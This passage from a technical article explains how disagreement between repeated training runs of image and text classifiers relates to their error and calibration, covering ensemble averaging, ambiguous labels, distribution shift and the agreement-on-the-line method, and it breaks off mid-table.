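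Agreement can't prove under-confidence in the same way. Suppose ten models agree on every input, each with a confidence of 0.6. They are under-confident by 0.4 if they are always right, but over-confident by 0.6 if they are always wrong. Without labels, we can't distinguish a shared error, where several models give the same wrong answer, from a shared correct answer.

With two classes, disagreement sets a lower limit on accuracy, because one of two disagreeing models must be right. Mean accuracy is therefore at least $d/2$. But $d/2$ is at most 0.5, and a two-class model's confidence is at least 0.5, so the limit can't prove that confidence is too low. With more classes, disagreement sets no lower limit, because both models can be wrong when they disagree.

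For two models and two classes, every disputed input adds one error to the pair's total and every shared error adds two. If $s$ is the share of inputs with a shared error,

$$\text{mean error} = \frac{d}{2} + s.$$

(With more classes, we must also add half the share of inputs on which the models give different wrong answers.) We can measure $d$ from unlabelled data, but not $s$. The disagreement equality holds exactly when the shared-error rate $s$ is half of $d$, and the signed gap is positive when $s$ is larger.

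The following table uses the earlier ensemble, in which 90% of models always predict the same class, so disagreement is 18% in every row. We also assume that each model's own confidence averages 0.86.

| How often the favoured class is correct | Shared errors | Mean error | A confidence of 0.86 is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1% | 10% | too low by 0.04 |
| 95% | 5% | 14% | right |
| 90% | 9% | 18% | too high by 0.04 |
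| 60% | 33% | 42% | too high by 0.28 |

The top row shows what to expect if the models' errors are independent, so that two models that each err on 10% of inputs both err on 1% of them. The third row shows what to expect if the vote shares are calibrated. From the same predictions, someone who assumes independent errors would conclude that the models are under-confident, while someone who assumes calibrated votes would conclude that they are over-confident. Finding out which row applies requires labels, which researchers have used to measure shared errors among language models.

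### What temperature does to each kind of disagreement

Temperature scaling never changes a predicted class, so it changes neither the ordinary count of disagreements nor the limit on mean accuracy. If two models disagree on 20% of inputs, their mean accuracy is at most 0.90, so any temperature that leaves their mean confidence above 0.90 is too low. Someone without labels could raise the temperature until mean confidence falls to 0.90, but this is only the smallest correction needed. If the models share many errors, the right temperature is higher.

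Divergence disagreement does depend on temperature. Take two classes, A and B, and let a model's score be the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. A score of +2 means A has a probability of 0.88, and a score of −2 means B does. The table shows how far apart two models with these scores are at three temperatures. It includes the Hellinger distance and two other measures that Schirmer and colleagues studied. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the two outputs are from their average and cannot exceed 0.69. The symmetrized Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the outputs directly in both directions and has no upper limit.

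| | $T = 0.5$ (scores ±4) | $T = 1$ (scores ±2) | $T = 2$ (scores ±1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence of each model | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Ordinary disagreement | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Symmetrized Kullback–Leibler divergence | 3.86 | 1.52 | 0.46 |

When two models disagree in this way, their divergence increases with their confidence, but this doesn't hold for models that predict the same class. If their scores are 4 and 1, the Hellinger distance between them is 0.29. Doubling the scores reduces it to 0.24 because both models become nearly certain of the same class, while halving the original scores reduces it to 0.22 because both models approach an even split. A fall in average divergence could therefore accompany either a rise or a fall in confidence.

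As the temperature approaches zero, the Hellinger distance between two models approaches 1 on inputs where they disagree and 0 where they agree, so its average over the inputs approaches the ordinary disagreement rate. We can therefore think of ordinary disagreement as the average distance between the models after each is made completely certain of its prediction.

Schirmer and colleagues pair each divergence with an error of the same kind, the distance between a model's output and an output that gives the correct class a probability of 1. Temperature affects this error and disagreement differently. If two models give scores of +2 and −2, one is right and the other wrong. Their mean Hellinger error is 0.53, and the Hellinger distance between them is 0.59. Doubling the temperature halves the scores, which raises the error only to 0.54 but lowers the distance to 0.34. Disagreement is now well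 below error instead of above it, although neither model's prediction has changed. Anyone who compares a divergence with the matching error therefore has to keep the temperature fixed, or the gap between them will partly reflect the choice of temperature.

A more basic limitation is that even a detailed comparison of two models' outputs doesn't show whether their predictions are correct. Divergence disagreement also isn't needed to tell whether models have become more confident, because mean confidence can be computed without labels.

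### Averaging calibrated forecasts

Many ensembles average their members' probabilities instead of counting votes, so the combined confidence depends directly on disagreement. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, show that the averaged forecast cannot be more confident than its members are on average, because each member gives its own predicted class at least as much probability as it gives the class the ensemble predicts. If all members predict the same class, the ensemble's confidence equals their mean confidence, so any loss of confidence comes from inputs on which they disagree.

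Suppose there are two classes and two members, each with a confidence of 0.9 on every input. Their average has a confidence of 0.9 where they agree and gives each class 0.5 where they disagree. If they disagree on 10% of inputs, mean confidence falls to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. The average's accuracy equals the members' mean accuracy if half the ties are broken correctly.

| Accuracy | Shared errors | Each member, at 0.90 | Their average, at 0.86 |
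| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 5% | calibrated | under-confident by 0.04 |
| 0.86 | 9% | over-confident by 0.04 | calibrated |
| 0.80 | 15% | over-confident by 0.10 | over-confident by 0.06 |

The middle column assumes that both members are equally accurate. Averaging lowers confidence by 0.04 in every row, which helps when the members are over-confident and hurts when they are calibrated. Confidence and disagreement are the same in all three rows, so you can't tell from them which row a given ensemble is in.

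Larger ensembles are usually more accurate than their members, which makes under-confidence more likely. Wu and Gales prove that if mean confidence equals accuracy for every member and for the ensemble, the ensemble cannot be more accurate than its average member. So if the members are calibrated in this sense and the ensemble is more accurate than their average, the ensemble must be under-confident. This result concerns overall averages, and Wu and Gales say that a complete theoretical answer for calibration at each level of confidence is still missing.

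In their experiments on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, averaging improved calibration for DenseNet, a fairly modern type of network, and worsened it for LeNet, a much older and smaller one. A single DenseNet had an accuracy of 76.0% and an ECE of 0.117, while an ensemble of DenseNets had an accuracy of 81.3% and an ECE of 0.025. A single LeNet had an accuracy of 42.1% and an ECE of 0.029, while the ensemble had an accuracy of 49.2% and an ECE of 0.116.

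ECE does not distinguish over-confidence from under-confidence, but these figures imply that the LeNet ensemble was under-confident. A model's mean confidence cannot differ from its accuracy by more than its ECE, so the single network's mean confidence was at most 45.0%. If that network was typical, the ensemble's mean confidence was also at most 45.0%, which is at least four percentage points below its accuracy of 49.2%.

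Even after Wu and Gales chose the best temperature for the members, the averaged forecasts were under-confident for all three network types they plotted. Applying a single temperature to the averaged output worked better and reduced the LeNet ensemble's ECE to 0.022. But choosing that temperature requires labels. A temperature chosen on familiar data may also be wrong after the data shifts, when the members may disagree more often and be less well calibrated.

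Statisticians who combine human experts' forecasts had found the same problem earlier. Averaging is the most popular method, according to Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*. But Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) showed in *Combining probability forecasts* that any non-trivial weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness, meaning that its probabilities are too far from 0 and 1. They therefore recommend recalibrating the average even when every forecaster is calibrated.

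The average of two calibrated predictions can be underconfident. Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and two doctors each use a different test that is right 80% of the time, with errors independent of the other's. Each doctor gives the disease a probability of 0.8 after a positive test and 0.2 after a negative one, so both are calibrated. If both tests are positive, the average is still 0.8, but the disease is present in 94% of such cases. Two independent positive tests are stronger evidence than one, and averaging doesn't account for this.

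Two networks trained on the same photographs are less independent than these doctors, because they share much of their information. If the second doctor merely read the first doctor's test result, the two would always agree, and 0.8 would be the right probability. The less independent two sources are, the more errors they share, and the less extra confidence their agreement justifies.

*Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) adds that averages tend to become more under-confident as the individual forecasts become more diverse. To correct this, the paper proposes discarding the lowest and highest forecasts before averaging. This would be the wrong remedy for forecasters who are all over-confident and nearly agree, because their average would be over-confident too. We can measure the diversity of the forecasts without knowing the outcomes, but we need the outcomes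 to measure each forecaster's calibration.

Disagreement between classifiers can therefore be evidence that their average forecast is under-confident, if there is good reason to believe that each classifier is calibrated on the data.

### When the likelier class is sometimes wrong

Some inputs don't determine their label. Suppose 70% of scans of a certain kind come from malignant tumours and 30% from benign ones, and nothing in the scans distinguishes them. The most accurate policy is to predict "malignant" every time. If every model does this, disagreement is zero and all the models are wrong on the same 30% of scans. Disagreement here can't distinguish models that give the prediction a probability of 0.7, which are calibrated, from models that give it 0.99, which are badly over-confident.

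Less accurate models could satisfy the disagreement equality on these scans. A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the most similar training example, so it would predict "malignant" about 70% of the time. Two such classifiers trained on separate data would disagree on 42% of the scans, and each would be wrong on 42%. As Jiang and colleagues recount, Nakkiran and Bansal proved the equality for nearest-neighbour classifiers under specific assumptions about the data. The best possible classifiers would be wrong on only 30% of the scans but would never disagree, so improving a model can make disagreement a worse estimate of its error.

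The limit on mean accuracy still holds however random the labels are, because two different predictions can't both match the same label. But the limit is uninformative when disagreement is zero.

Human annotators often disagree about ambiguous inputs, and developers usually keep only the majority label. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied the consequences with artificial data in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*. In one cluster of inputs, annotators would choose one class with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, so the majority label was always the first class. They trained a small network on majority labels and also used majority labels to choose a temperature.

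The procedure chose a temperature of 0.62, which raised the network's confidence. Its ECE fell from 3.3% to 1.1% against the majority labels but rose from 6.3% to 9.6% against labels drawn at random from the annotators' probabilities. If several models all predicted the majority class in this cluster, they would never disagree there. Their error rate would be zero against the majority labels but 30% against the randomly drawn ones, so the disagreement equality would hold only for the majority labels.

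Whether a classifier appears overconfident or underconfident can depend on which label counts as correct. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) uses sentence pairs whose logical relationship was judged by 100 people each. It considers an ideal classifier whose probabilities exactly match the shares of human votes. This classifier always predicts the majority's answer, so its accuracy is 1.00, but its ECE is 0.25, compared with 0.14 for a trained language model that was right only 74% of the time.

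The ideal classifier always matches the majority's answer, so an ECE of 0.25 means that its average confidence is 0.75 and that it is under-confident by the majority's standard. If the correct answer is instead that of a randomly chosen annotator, the same classifier is calibrated and wrong a quarter of the time. If developers raised its confidence to 0.99 to match the majority's answers, it would be over-confident by 0.24 about a random annotator's answer. Identical copies of the classifier would never disagree in any of these cases.

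## Experiments with repeated training runs

Standard image datasets have a label for every image, so researchers can easily measure error and disagreement on the same inputs and see which is larger. By training the same kind of network many times and changing only one thing between runs, they can also see what affects the signed gap between the two.

According to Jiang and colleagues, Nakkiran and Bansal in 2020 drew two separate training sets of equal size, trained one model on each until it made no mistakes on its own set, and compared the models' predictions on new inputs. The disagreement rate nearly equalled the error rate. This held for neural networks, decision trees and kernel support vector machines (an older type of classifier). When Nakkiran and Bansal changed the size of the training sets, disagreement rose and fell with error.

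This result has limited use for monitoring, because the second model needs a second labelled training set as large as the first. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues trained both networks on the same data instead. Disagreement fell only a little below error, though one might expect a much larger gap because two such networks could make nearly the same predictions.

### Four ways to repeat a run

Most of their experiments used ResNet18, a small image network, and stopped training once it classified every training picture correctly. For their most detailed measurements, they trained ensembles of 100 networks, each on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The runs differed in one of four ways: both the training pictures and the network's random starting values, only the pictures, only the starting values, or only the order of the pictures.

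Jiang and colleagues print the gap between error and disagreement without its sign. The table restores it. (Rounding affects some last digits.)

| Pictures | What differs between runs | Mean error | Mean disagreement | Signed gap | CACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Training data and starting values | 0.336 | 0.348 | −0.012 | 0.044 |
| CIFAR-10 | Training data | 0.341 | 0.354 | −0.013 | 0.049 |
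| CIFAR-10 | Starting values | 0.337 | 0.307 | +0.030 | 0.098 |
| CIFAR-10 | Order | 0.335 | 0.302 | +0.033 | 0.101 |
| CIFAR-100 | Training data and starting values | 0.679 | 0.695 | −0.016 | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-100 | Training data | 0.682 | 0.698 | −0.015 | 0.135 |
| CIFAR-100 | Starting values | 0.681 | 0.595 | +0.087 | 0.382 |
| CIFAR-100 | Order | 0.679 | 0.588 | +0.091 | 0.393 |

In both collections, disagreement is slightly higher than error when the training data differ, so the vote shares are slightly under-confident on an average that gives lopsided votes more weight. When the networks share their training data, disagreement is lower than error and the vote shares are over-confident. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of error between single runs was about 0.015 to 0.020, so an average over 100 runs is accurate to about 0.002. The smallest gap in the table is several times larger than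 that.

Mean error is almost the same in all four CIFAR-10 rows, while disagreement ranges from 0.302 to 0.354. Someone without labels who used disagreement to estimate the error rate would therefore get a different estimate depending on how they had repeated the training. They couldn't tell from the disagreement rate alone whether the estimate was too high or too low, but in these experiments they could have predicted it from knowing whether the networks had shared training data.

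The size of the gap does not reliably indicate how badly calibrated the votes are. Larger gaps come with larger values of CACE within each collection, but not always between collections. The CIFAR-100 networks trained on separate data have a gap about half that of the CIFAR-10 networks that differ only in their starting values (0.016 against 0.030), but their CACE is higher (0.130 against 0.098).

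Jiang and colleagues also trained pairs of ResNet18 networks under many settings, varying network width, learning rate and three other choices. Error was typically between 0.9 and 1 times disagreement when the two networks trained on separate data, and between 1 and 1.3 times when they trained on shared data. Results were similar on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and for CIFAR-10 networks that trained on only 2,000 pictures and misclassified more than half of the test pictures.

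On CIFAR-10, disagreement accounted for at least 94% of the variation in error across these settings. This partly reflects a large difference between networks trained with randomly altered copies of the pictures and those trained without them. Within each group, disagreement between runs that differed only in the order of their training data accounted for about 73% of the variation. Disagreement is therefore better at separating good training settings from bad ones than at ranking similarly good settings.

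The disagreement between one pair of networks also gave a rough estimate of the error rate. For CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their initial weights, this estimate was off by an average of 11% of the error rate. Averaging the disagreement of four pairs reduced this to 3%.

### Why sharing the training data flips the sign

Every training set has accidental gaps. One might contain few pictures of cats seen from behind, and networks trained on it will tend to make the same mistakes on those cats, while networks trained on other sets will make different mistakes. Training networks on the same data therefore turns some of their disagreements into shared errors, but each network still learns from as many pictures as it would with its own training set, so its average error rate doesn't change.

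We can make this exact with the vote shares. For a given input, let $v_k(S)$ be the share of networks trained on the set $S$ that predict class $k$. Two networks trained on the same set agree with probability $\sum_k v_k(S)^2$. If they train on independently drawn sets, we must average the vote shares over all possible sets before squaring them. The average of a square exceeds the square of an average by the variance, so, averaging over training sets,

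$$\text{disagreement}_{\text{separate}} - \text{disagreement}_{\text{shared}} = \sum_k \text{Var}_S\bigl[v_k(S)\bigr] \ge 0.$$

Suppose a picture belongs to one of two classes. For half of all possible training sets, 90% of the networks trained on the set classify the picture correctly, and for the other half only 50% do. The mean error is 30% whether or not two networks share their training data. Two networks trained on separate data are each correct with probability 0.7, so they disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Two networks trained on the same data disagree 18% of the time for half of the sets and 50% for the other half, which averages 34%. Sharing the data therefore raises the signed gap (error minus disagreement) from −12 to −4 percentage points.

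In this example the gap stays negative, so the formula alone doesn't explain the change of sign. Sharing data always raises the gap on average, but whether the gap becomes positive depends on its starting value. The votes of the networks with separate data were almost calibrated, with a gap just below zero. Sharing the data lowered disagreement by about 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 10 points on CIFAR-100, which was more than enough to make the gap positive.

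The same argument applies to anything else the runs share, since holding a source of randomness fixed can only lower average disagreement. But giving all the networks the same starting values while varying their data made no visible difference to the gap.

The CIFAR-10 networks trained on the same data disagreed 88% as often as those trained on separate data. Data order cannot fully explain this, because runs with the same order and different starting values disagree just as much. Jiang and colleagues considered the possibility that runs with different orders may settle into different solutions, as if their data were separate, because they see different pictures at the start of training. They find a hypothesis by Allen-Zhu and Li more promising, in which different starting values lead networks to rely on different features of the same pictures.

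A developer who wants the most accurate classifier will normally train it on all the available data, so any second network will be trained on the same data. Based on the table, disagreement between the two would then understate the error rate by about a tenth on CIFAR-10 and slightly more on CIFAR-100. Splitting the data in two would remove this bias, but each network would then learn from half as many images, and its error rate would no longer be that of the classifier in use.

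### Models that disagree more or less than they err

Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, measured the same two quantities for a different purpose. They wanted to know when a majority vote is much more accurate than a single model, and found that the answer depends on the ratio of mean disagreement to mean error. This ratio carries the same sign as the gap, because

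$$\text{signed gap} = \text{mean error} \times (1 - \text{ratio}).$$

A ratio below 1 therefore means the votes are over-confident, and a ratio above 1 means they are under-confident. Lopsided votes again count for more in the ratio. On CIFAR-10, the networks of Jiang and colleagues have a ratio of 1.04 when trained on separate data and 0.91 when they differ only in starting values.

Theisen and colleagues found that much depends on whether a model has enough capacity to fit every training label.

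| Models | Task | Ratio of disagreement to error | Votes on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18 that doesn't fit all training labels | CIFAR-10 | Above 1 | Under-confident |
| ResNet18 that fits them all | CIFAR-10 | Below 1 for many settings | Often over-confident |
| Large random-feature classifiers | Digits, thyroid disease, toxicity of chemicals | Below 1 | Over-confident |
| Fine-tuned BERT | Seven language tasks | Below 1 | Over-confident |
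| Bayesian neural networks | CIFAR-10, film reviews | Above 1 | Under-confident |

Random-feature classifiers apply a simple rule to many randomly chosen combinations of the inputs. BERT is a language model from 2018. Theisen and colleagues took 25 separately pre-trained versions of it and trained them further on each task. The Bayesian networks are sampled at random from the networks that are reasonably consistent with the training data, so they do not fit every label.

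For random-feature classifiers, the ratio rises with the number of features until the classifier can just fit all the training labels, then falls. The ratio for ResNet18 can also peak and then drop sharply. One plausible reason is that very large models average out much of their own randomness, so repeated runs become more alike while many of their errors remain. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, the ratio rises up to the same point but then stays constant, because a tree stops growing once it has fitted its training data.

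This also explains why under-confident votes and useful ensembles go together. With two classes, Theisen and colleagues prove that

$$\text{error of the majority vote} \le 2 \times \text{mean error} - \text{mean disagreement}.$$

If the models err on 10% of inputs and disagree on 14%, the majority vote errs on at most 6%. If they disagree on 8%, the same bound rises to 12%, and a separate theorem guarantees only that the vote is no worse than the average model. Both results require that inputs on which a minority of the models errs outnumber those on which a similarly sized majority errs. This condition held in most tests but was slightly violated on two of the language tasks.

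Calculating the ratio requires labels, but a developer could often guess the sign of the gap correctly from the kind of model they have trained. Large networks that fit all their training labels and share their data tend to have over-confident votes, but there are exceptions, including some of the networks in the next experiment.

### From photographs to cartoons and sketches

Jiang and colleagues tested the equality under distribution shift with PACS, a collection of pictures in seven classes and four styles (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches). They trained five pairs of ResNet50 networks on each style, using the same pictures for both networks in a pair, and tested them on all four styles. They did this both with networks that started from random weights and with networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The table shows some of the results for the pre-trained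 networks.

| Trained on | Tested on | Mean error | Mean disagreement | Signed gap | CACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs | Photographs | 0.025 | 0.032 | −0.008 | 0.05 |
| Art | Photographs | 0.051 | 0.059 | −0.008 | 0.03 |
| Cartoons | Art | 0.256 | 0.253 | +0.002 | 0.11 |
| Art | Sketches | 0.387 | 0.364 | +0.023 | 0.24 |
| Photographs | Art | 0.332 | 0.265 | +0.067 | 0.29 |
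| Sketches | Art | 0.519 | 0.414 | +0.104 | 0.43 |
| Sketches | Photographs | 0.520 | 0.291 | +0.230 | 0.52 |
| Photographs | Cartoons | 0.672 | 0.210 | +0.462 | 1.07 |
| Photographs | Sketches | 0.718 | 0.250 | +0.468 | 0.85 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the equality holds approximately for all combinations of training and test style except those in the last three rows. This is a generous use of "approximately", since it includes the networks trained on sketches, which misclassified 52% of art but disagreed on 41%. Still, it is surprising that the equality ever holds so well on a style the networks were not trained on. Networks trained on cartoons had an error rate of 3% on cartoons and 26% on art, and their disagreement rose almost exactly as much.

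The sign of the gap was more consistent than its size. When the pre-trained networks were tested on their own style, the gap was negative for all four styles, by at most 1.7 points, although the two networks in each pair shared their training data. These gaps may be partly chance, since they are small and come from only ten networks per style. On unfamiliar styles, the gap was positive in 11 of 12 combinations. The exception was networks trained on art and tested on photographs, where the error rate stayed at 5%. In PACS, every shift that greatly increased the error rate also made the votes over-confident.

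Disagreement severely underestimated error when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons. Pairs of networks disagreed on 21% of the cartoons, which would suggest an accuracy of 79%, but their accuracy was 33%. Their mean error of 67% therefore exceeded their disagreement by 46 percentage points. The two networks in a pair must have given the same wrong answer for at least 46% of the cartoons, because identical wrong answers are the only outcome that adds more to mean error than to disagreement.

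Disagreement didn't even rank the styles correctly by error for these networks. They disagreed more on art than on cartoons or sketches, although they made less than half as many errors on art. Disagreement also varied widely between pairs of networks. On sketches, its standard deviation was 13.5 percentage points, so one pair could easily disagree on 12% of the sketches and another on 38%.

Pre-training, which gives both networks the same features to begin with, does not seem to be the cause, because networks that started from random values did no better on the same combinations. After training on photographs, they erred on 78% of sketches and disagreed on 24%. They also failed where the pre-trained networks had succeeded, such as on art after training on cartoons. There they erred on 69% of images and disagreed on 42%, while the pre-trained networks erred on 26% and disagreed on 25%. Jiang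 and colleagues found this result counter-intuitive because they had expected pre-training to make networks disagree too rarely.

In these results, the gap is mostly larger where calibration is worse. The combinations with the four largest gaps also have the four largest CACE values. This is roughly what one would expect if calibration explains the equality, since a large gap is impossible when CACE is small.

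### When calibration worsens and the gap does not

Kirsch and Gal examined the same relation within a single dataset and reached a different conclusion. They trained 25 WideResNets, a wider version of ResNet, on CIFAR-10. They then tested the models on new CIFAR-10 images and on CINIC-10, which adds downsized ImageNet images of the same ten classes.

For each dataset, the researchers started with the images on which the networks disagreed least and gradually added images with more disagreement. At each step they calculated three measures of calibration: ECE, CACE and an error computed separately for each class. All three worsened as disagreement increased, on both familiar and shifted images, and all three were worse overall on CINIC-10. The gap between error and disagreement became almost constant, while error continued to rise nearly linearly with disagreement.

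Kirsch and Gal rule out the possibility that the CINIC-10 curve flattens simply because later steps add very few pictures. The first group contains 50,000 pictures, and each later step adds about 10,000. They also saw calibration worsen in the same way on ImageNet, and on PACS with an ensemble of five different types of pre-trained network. They conclude that measures of calibration do not explain the close relation between error and disagreement.

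This conclusion is right about the theorem, which only sets an upper limit on the gap between disagreement and error. The theorem explains why the gap is near zero when votes are nearly calibrated, as on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but not why error still tracks disagreement after calibration worsens.

The formula for the signed gap offers part of an explanation, because it gives little weight to inputs on which the classifiers disagree. With two classes, over-confidence at a vote share of 0.6 would have to be four times as high as at 0.9 to add the same amount to the gap.

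Part of the worsening in calibration is also unavoidable. If the networks vote unanimously on a group of pictures and are right on 99% of them, the vote share differs from their accuracy by only one percentage point. This gap can be larger on harder pictures, so calibration measures will tend to look best where disagreement is lowest, even if nothing else about the networks changes.

Errors may also follow regular patterns that have little to do with calibration. In *How many classifiers do we need?*, Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024) compared how often most networks in an ensemble are wrong with how often two randomly chosen networks are both wrong. For a given set of pictures, the ratio was nearly constant across network types and training settings, and often close to 4/3. At that ratio, if two networks are both wrong on 6% of pictures, most of the ensemble is wrong on about 8%. The pattern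 also held on CIFAR-10.1, a mildly shifted set of test pictures. This regularity might help make error and disagreement rise and fall together, but it concerns the majority vote, and its connection to the flat gap is speculative.

The finding means that someone judging confidence from disagreement could not conclude that calibration was stable, even if they had a way to know that the gap was stable.

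Adding a previously measured gap to disagreement gives a useful estimate of error only if the gap is the same on new data. In PACS, the gap for pre-trained networks further trained on photographs ranged from about −1 to +47 points, depending on the style of picture.

Kirsch and Gal repeated their analysis with an ensemble that averages the networks' probabilities instead of counting their votes. They found that the averaged probabilities were better calibrated, and they suggest that each network's probabilities are better calibrated than its vote, which in effect gives one class a probability of 100%.

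### Calibration under realistic shifts

More recent work on calibration also usually examines averaged probabilities. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with naturally occurring shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner, tissue slides with a different stain, and wildlife photographs from new locations. They point out that most earlier work on calibration under shift used artificially corrupted pictures, and that its conclusions do not always hold for real shifts.

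They found that ensembles were better calibrated than single models on both familiar and shifted data, whichever method of correcting confidence they used. Models that started from large pre-trained networks were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembles of these pre-trained models gave the best results overall. Pre-trained networks also did better on PACS, but Theisen and colleagues' BERT models show that pre-training does not guarantee calibrated votes.

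Improving calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar data. For single models, the most effective remedy was adding a few unrelated pictures of textures to the data used to correct their confidence. For ensembles, this made the trade-off worse. Newer methods designed for shifted data did not necessarily improve much on simpler ones.

Under shift, correcting each model's confidence before averaging worked better than correcting the average afterwards. Wu and Gales, who tested on familiar data, found it better to apply one temperature to the average, because averaging calibrated models gives an under-confident forecast. That under-confidence is an error on familiar data, but under shift it can offset the models' tendency to become over-confident.

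Disagreement probably contributes to the benefit, because it lowers the confidence of the averaged prediction without requiring a new temperature. But the reduction depends on how much the models differ, not on how often they are wrong. Averaging would do little for networks like those trained on photographs in PACS, which gave the same wrong answer for almost half of the cartoons.

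## Comparisons across many different models

The gap between error and disagreement can change so much under distribution shift that a gap measured on familiar data is a poor correction for new data. A developer who has many different networks can try something else, which is to see how far the agreement between pairs of networks falls on the new data and assume that accuracy falls in the same way. (Agreement is the share of inputs on which two models predict the same class, so it equals 1 minus disagreement.)

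### Two lines that coincide

Miller and colleagues (2021) plotted many models' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on familiar data, and found that for many shifts the points lie close to a straight line. Drawing that line requires labels for the shifted data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) that the agreement between pairs of networks, which can be measured without labels, often follows almost the same line when plotted the same way.

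They tested hundreds of networks on more than 20 shifts, and many of their pairs combined networks of different designs. Agreement followed a line on the shifts where accuracy did, with nearly the same slope and intercept, and was scattered where accuracy was scattered. On six of their eight main shifts, a line accounted for at least 97% of the variation in both. On Camelyon17, which contains tissue slides from several hospitals, it accounted for only 26% of the variation in accuracy and 23% of the variation in agreement.

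The points fit a line best after a probit transform ($\Phi^{-1}$). This converts each percentage to the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

The theorem about calibrated votes doesn't explain this pattern, because it concerns repeated runs of one training procedure. The lines also match for pairs of models with different designs and for versions of one network saved at different stages of training, and in these cases agreement does not equal accuracy. Baek and colleagues also tried older kinds of model, including random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers. These models' agreement often followed a line, but not the same line as their accuracy.

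### From agreement to accuracy

To predict accuracy on shifted data, one can proceed as follows:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled familiar data.
2. Measure the agreement of every pair of models on the familiar data and on the unlabelled shifted data.
3. Convert the agreements to the probit scale and fit a line through them, which gives a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$.
4. Apply the same line to each model's familiar accuracy, then convert the result back to a percentage.

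In symbols, the last step is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy}) + b.$$

Suppose pairs of models that agree on 95% of familiar inputs agree on 84.5% of shifted ones, and pairs that agree on 85% of familiar inputs agree on 70.2% of shifted ones. On a probit scale, the line through these points has a slope of about 0.8 and an intercept of about −0.3. For a model that is 90% accurate on familiar inputs, the line predicts 77% accuracy on shifted ones.

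Baek and colleagues call this method ALine-S. They usually got better results from a second version, ALine-D, which also uses each pair's own agreement on the shifted data. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the familiar accuracies of two models and $G$ their agreement, and let a prime mark the same quantities on shifted data. If accuracy and agreement follow the same line, then

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(A_1') + \Phi^{-1}(A_2')}{2} = \Phi^{-1}(G') + a\left[\frac{\Phi^{-1}(A_1) + \Phi^{-1}(A_2)}{2} - \Phi^{-1}(G)\right].$$

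The bracket contains the difference between accuracy and agreement on familiar data, where labels exist. ALine-D multiplies this difference by the slope and adds it to the agreement on the shifted data. If two models are each right on 90% of familiar inputs and agree on 95% of them, their estimated accuracy on the shifted inputs is 77% when they agree on 84.5% of those inputs and 71% when they agree on 80%. Each pair of models supplies one equation, so three models, which form three pairs, are enough to solve for each model's accuracy.

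This is why the method needs the lines to match but doesn't need the votes to be calibrated. In the example, familiar error is 10% and disagreement 5%, while shifted error is 23% and disagreement 15.5%. The signed gap grows from 5 points to about 8, so the votes are over-confident and the disagreement equality fails on both sets of data. The estimate is still correct because accuracy and agreement move along the same line. If the lines had the same slope but different intercepts, every estimate would be off in the same direction.

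### What the estimate says about confidence

Comparing the estimate with a model's mean confidence would show whether the model is over-confident. This conclusion would depend on the two lines matching, not on the votes being calibrated.

The results of Baek and colleagues indicate roughly how precise such a verdict could be, although their paper does not use them for this purpose. One of the rival methods they tested uses a model's mean confidence as the estimate of its accuracy, so the method's average error is the average distance between mean confidence and accuracy. The table compares this error with the errors of plain agreement and ALine-D, in percentage points.

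| Shifted data | Plain agreement | ALine-D | Mean confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 5.98 | 1.11 | 4.51 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 5.42 | 3.93 | 8.23 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial snow | 2.57 | 1.32 | 5.94 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 8.99 | 1.30 | 2.89 |
| Cell images (RxRx1) | 8.69 | 0.27 | 2.46 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 6.79 | 5.47 | 13.30 |
| Wildlife photographs (iWildCam) | 7.35 | 4.95 | 4.46 |

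On the snowy pictures, mean confidence was typically off by 6 points and the accuracy estimate by a little over 1, so the estimate would usually reveal whether a model was over- or under-confident. On the wildlife photographs, where agreement didn't follow a clear line, the estimate was less accurate than the mean confidence it would be used to check. The figures for mean confidence don't show how many models were over-confident and how many were under-confident.

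However, the estimate seems to err in one direction. Baek and colleagues report the slope and intercept of both lines for six shifts with a close fit, which is enough to calculate how much the agreement line overestimates accuracy. The last column gives this overestimate for a model with a familiar accuracy of 95% on the CIFAR sets, 75% on ImageNetV2 and 50% on the satellite images.

| Shifted data | Accuracy line (slope, intercept) | Agreement line (slope, intercept) | Overestimate, in points |
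| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842, −0.216 | 0.857, −0.205 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, −0.287 | 0.839, −0.226 | 4.0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946, −0.309 | 0.972, −0.274 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.834, −0.228 | 0.870, −0.239 | 1.0 |
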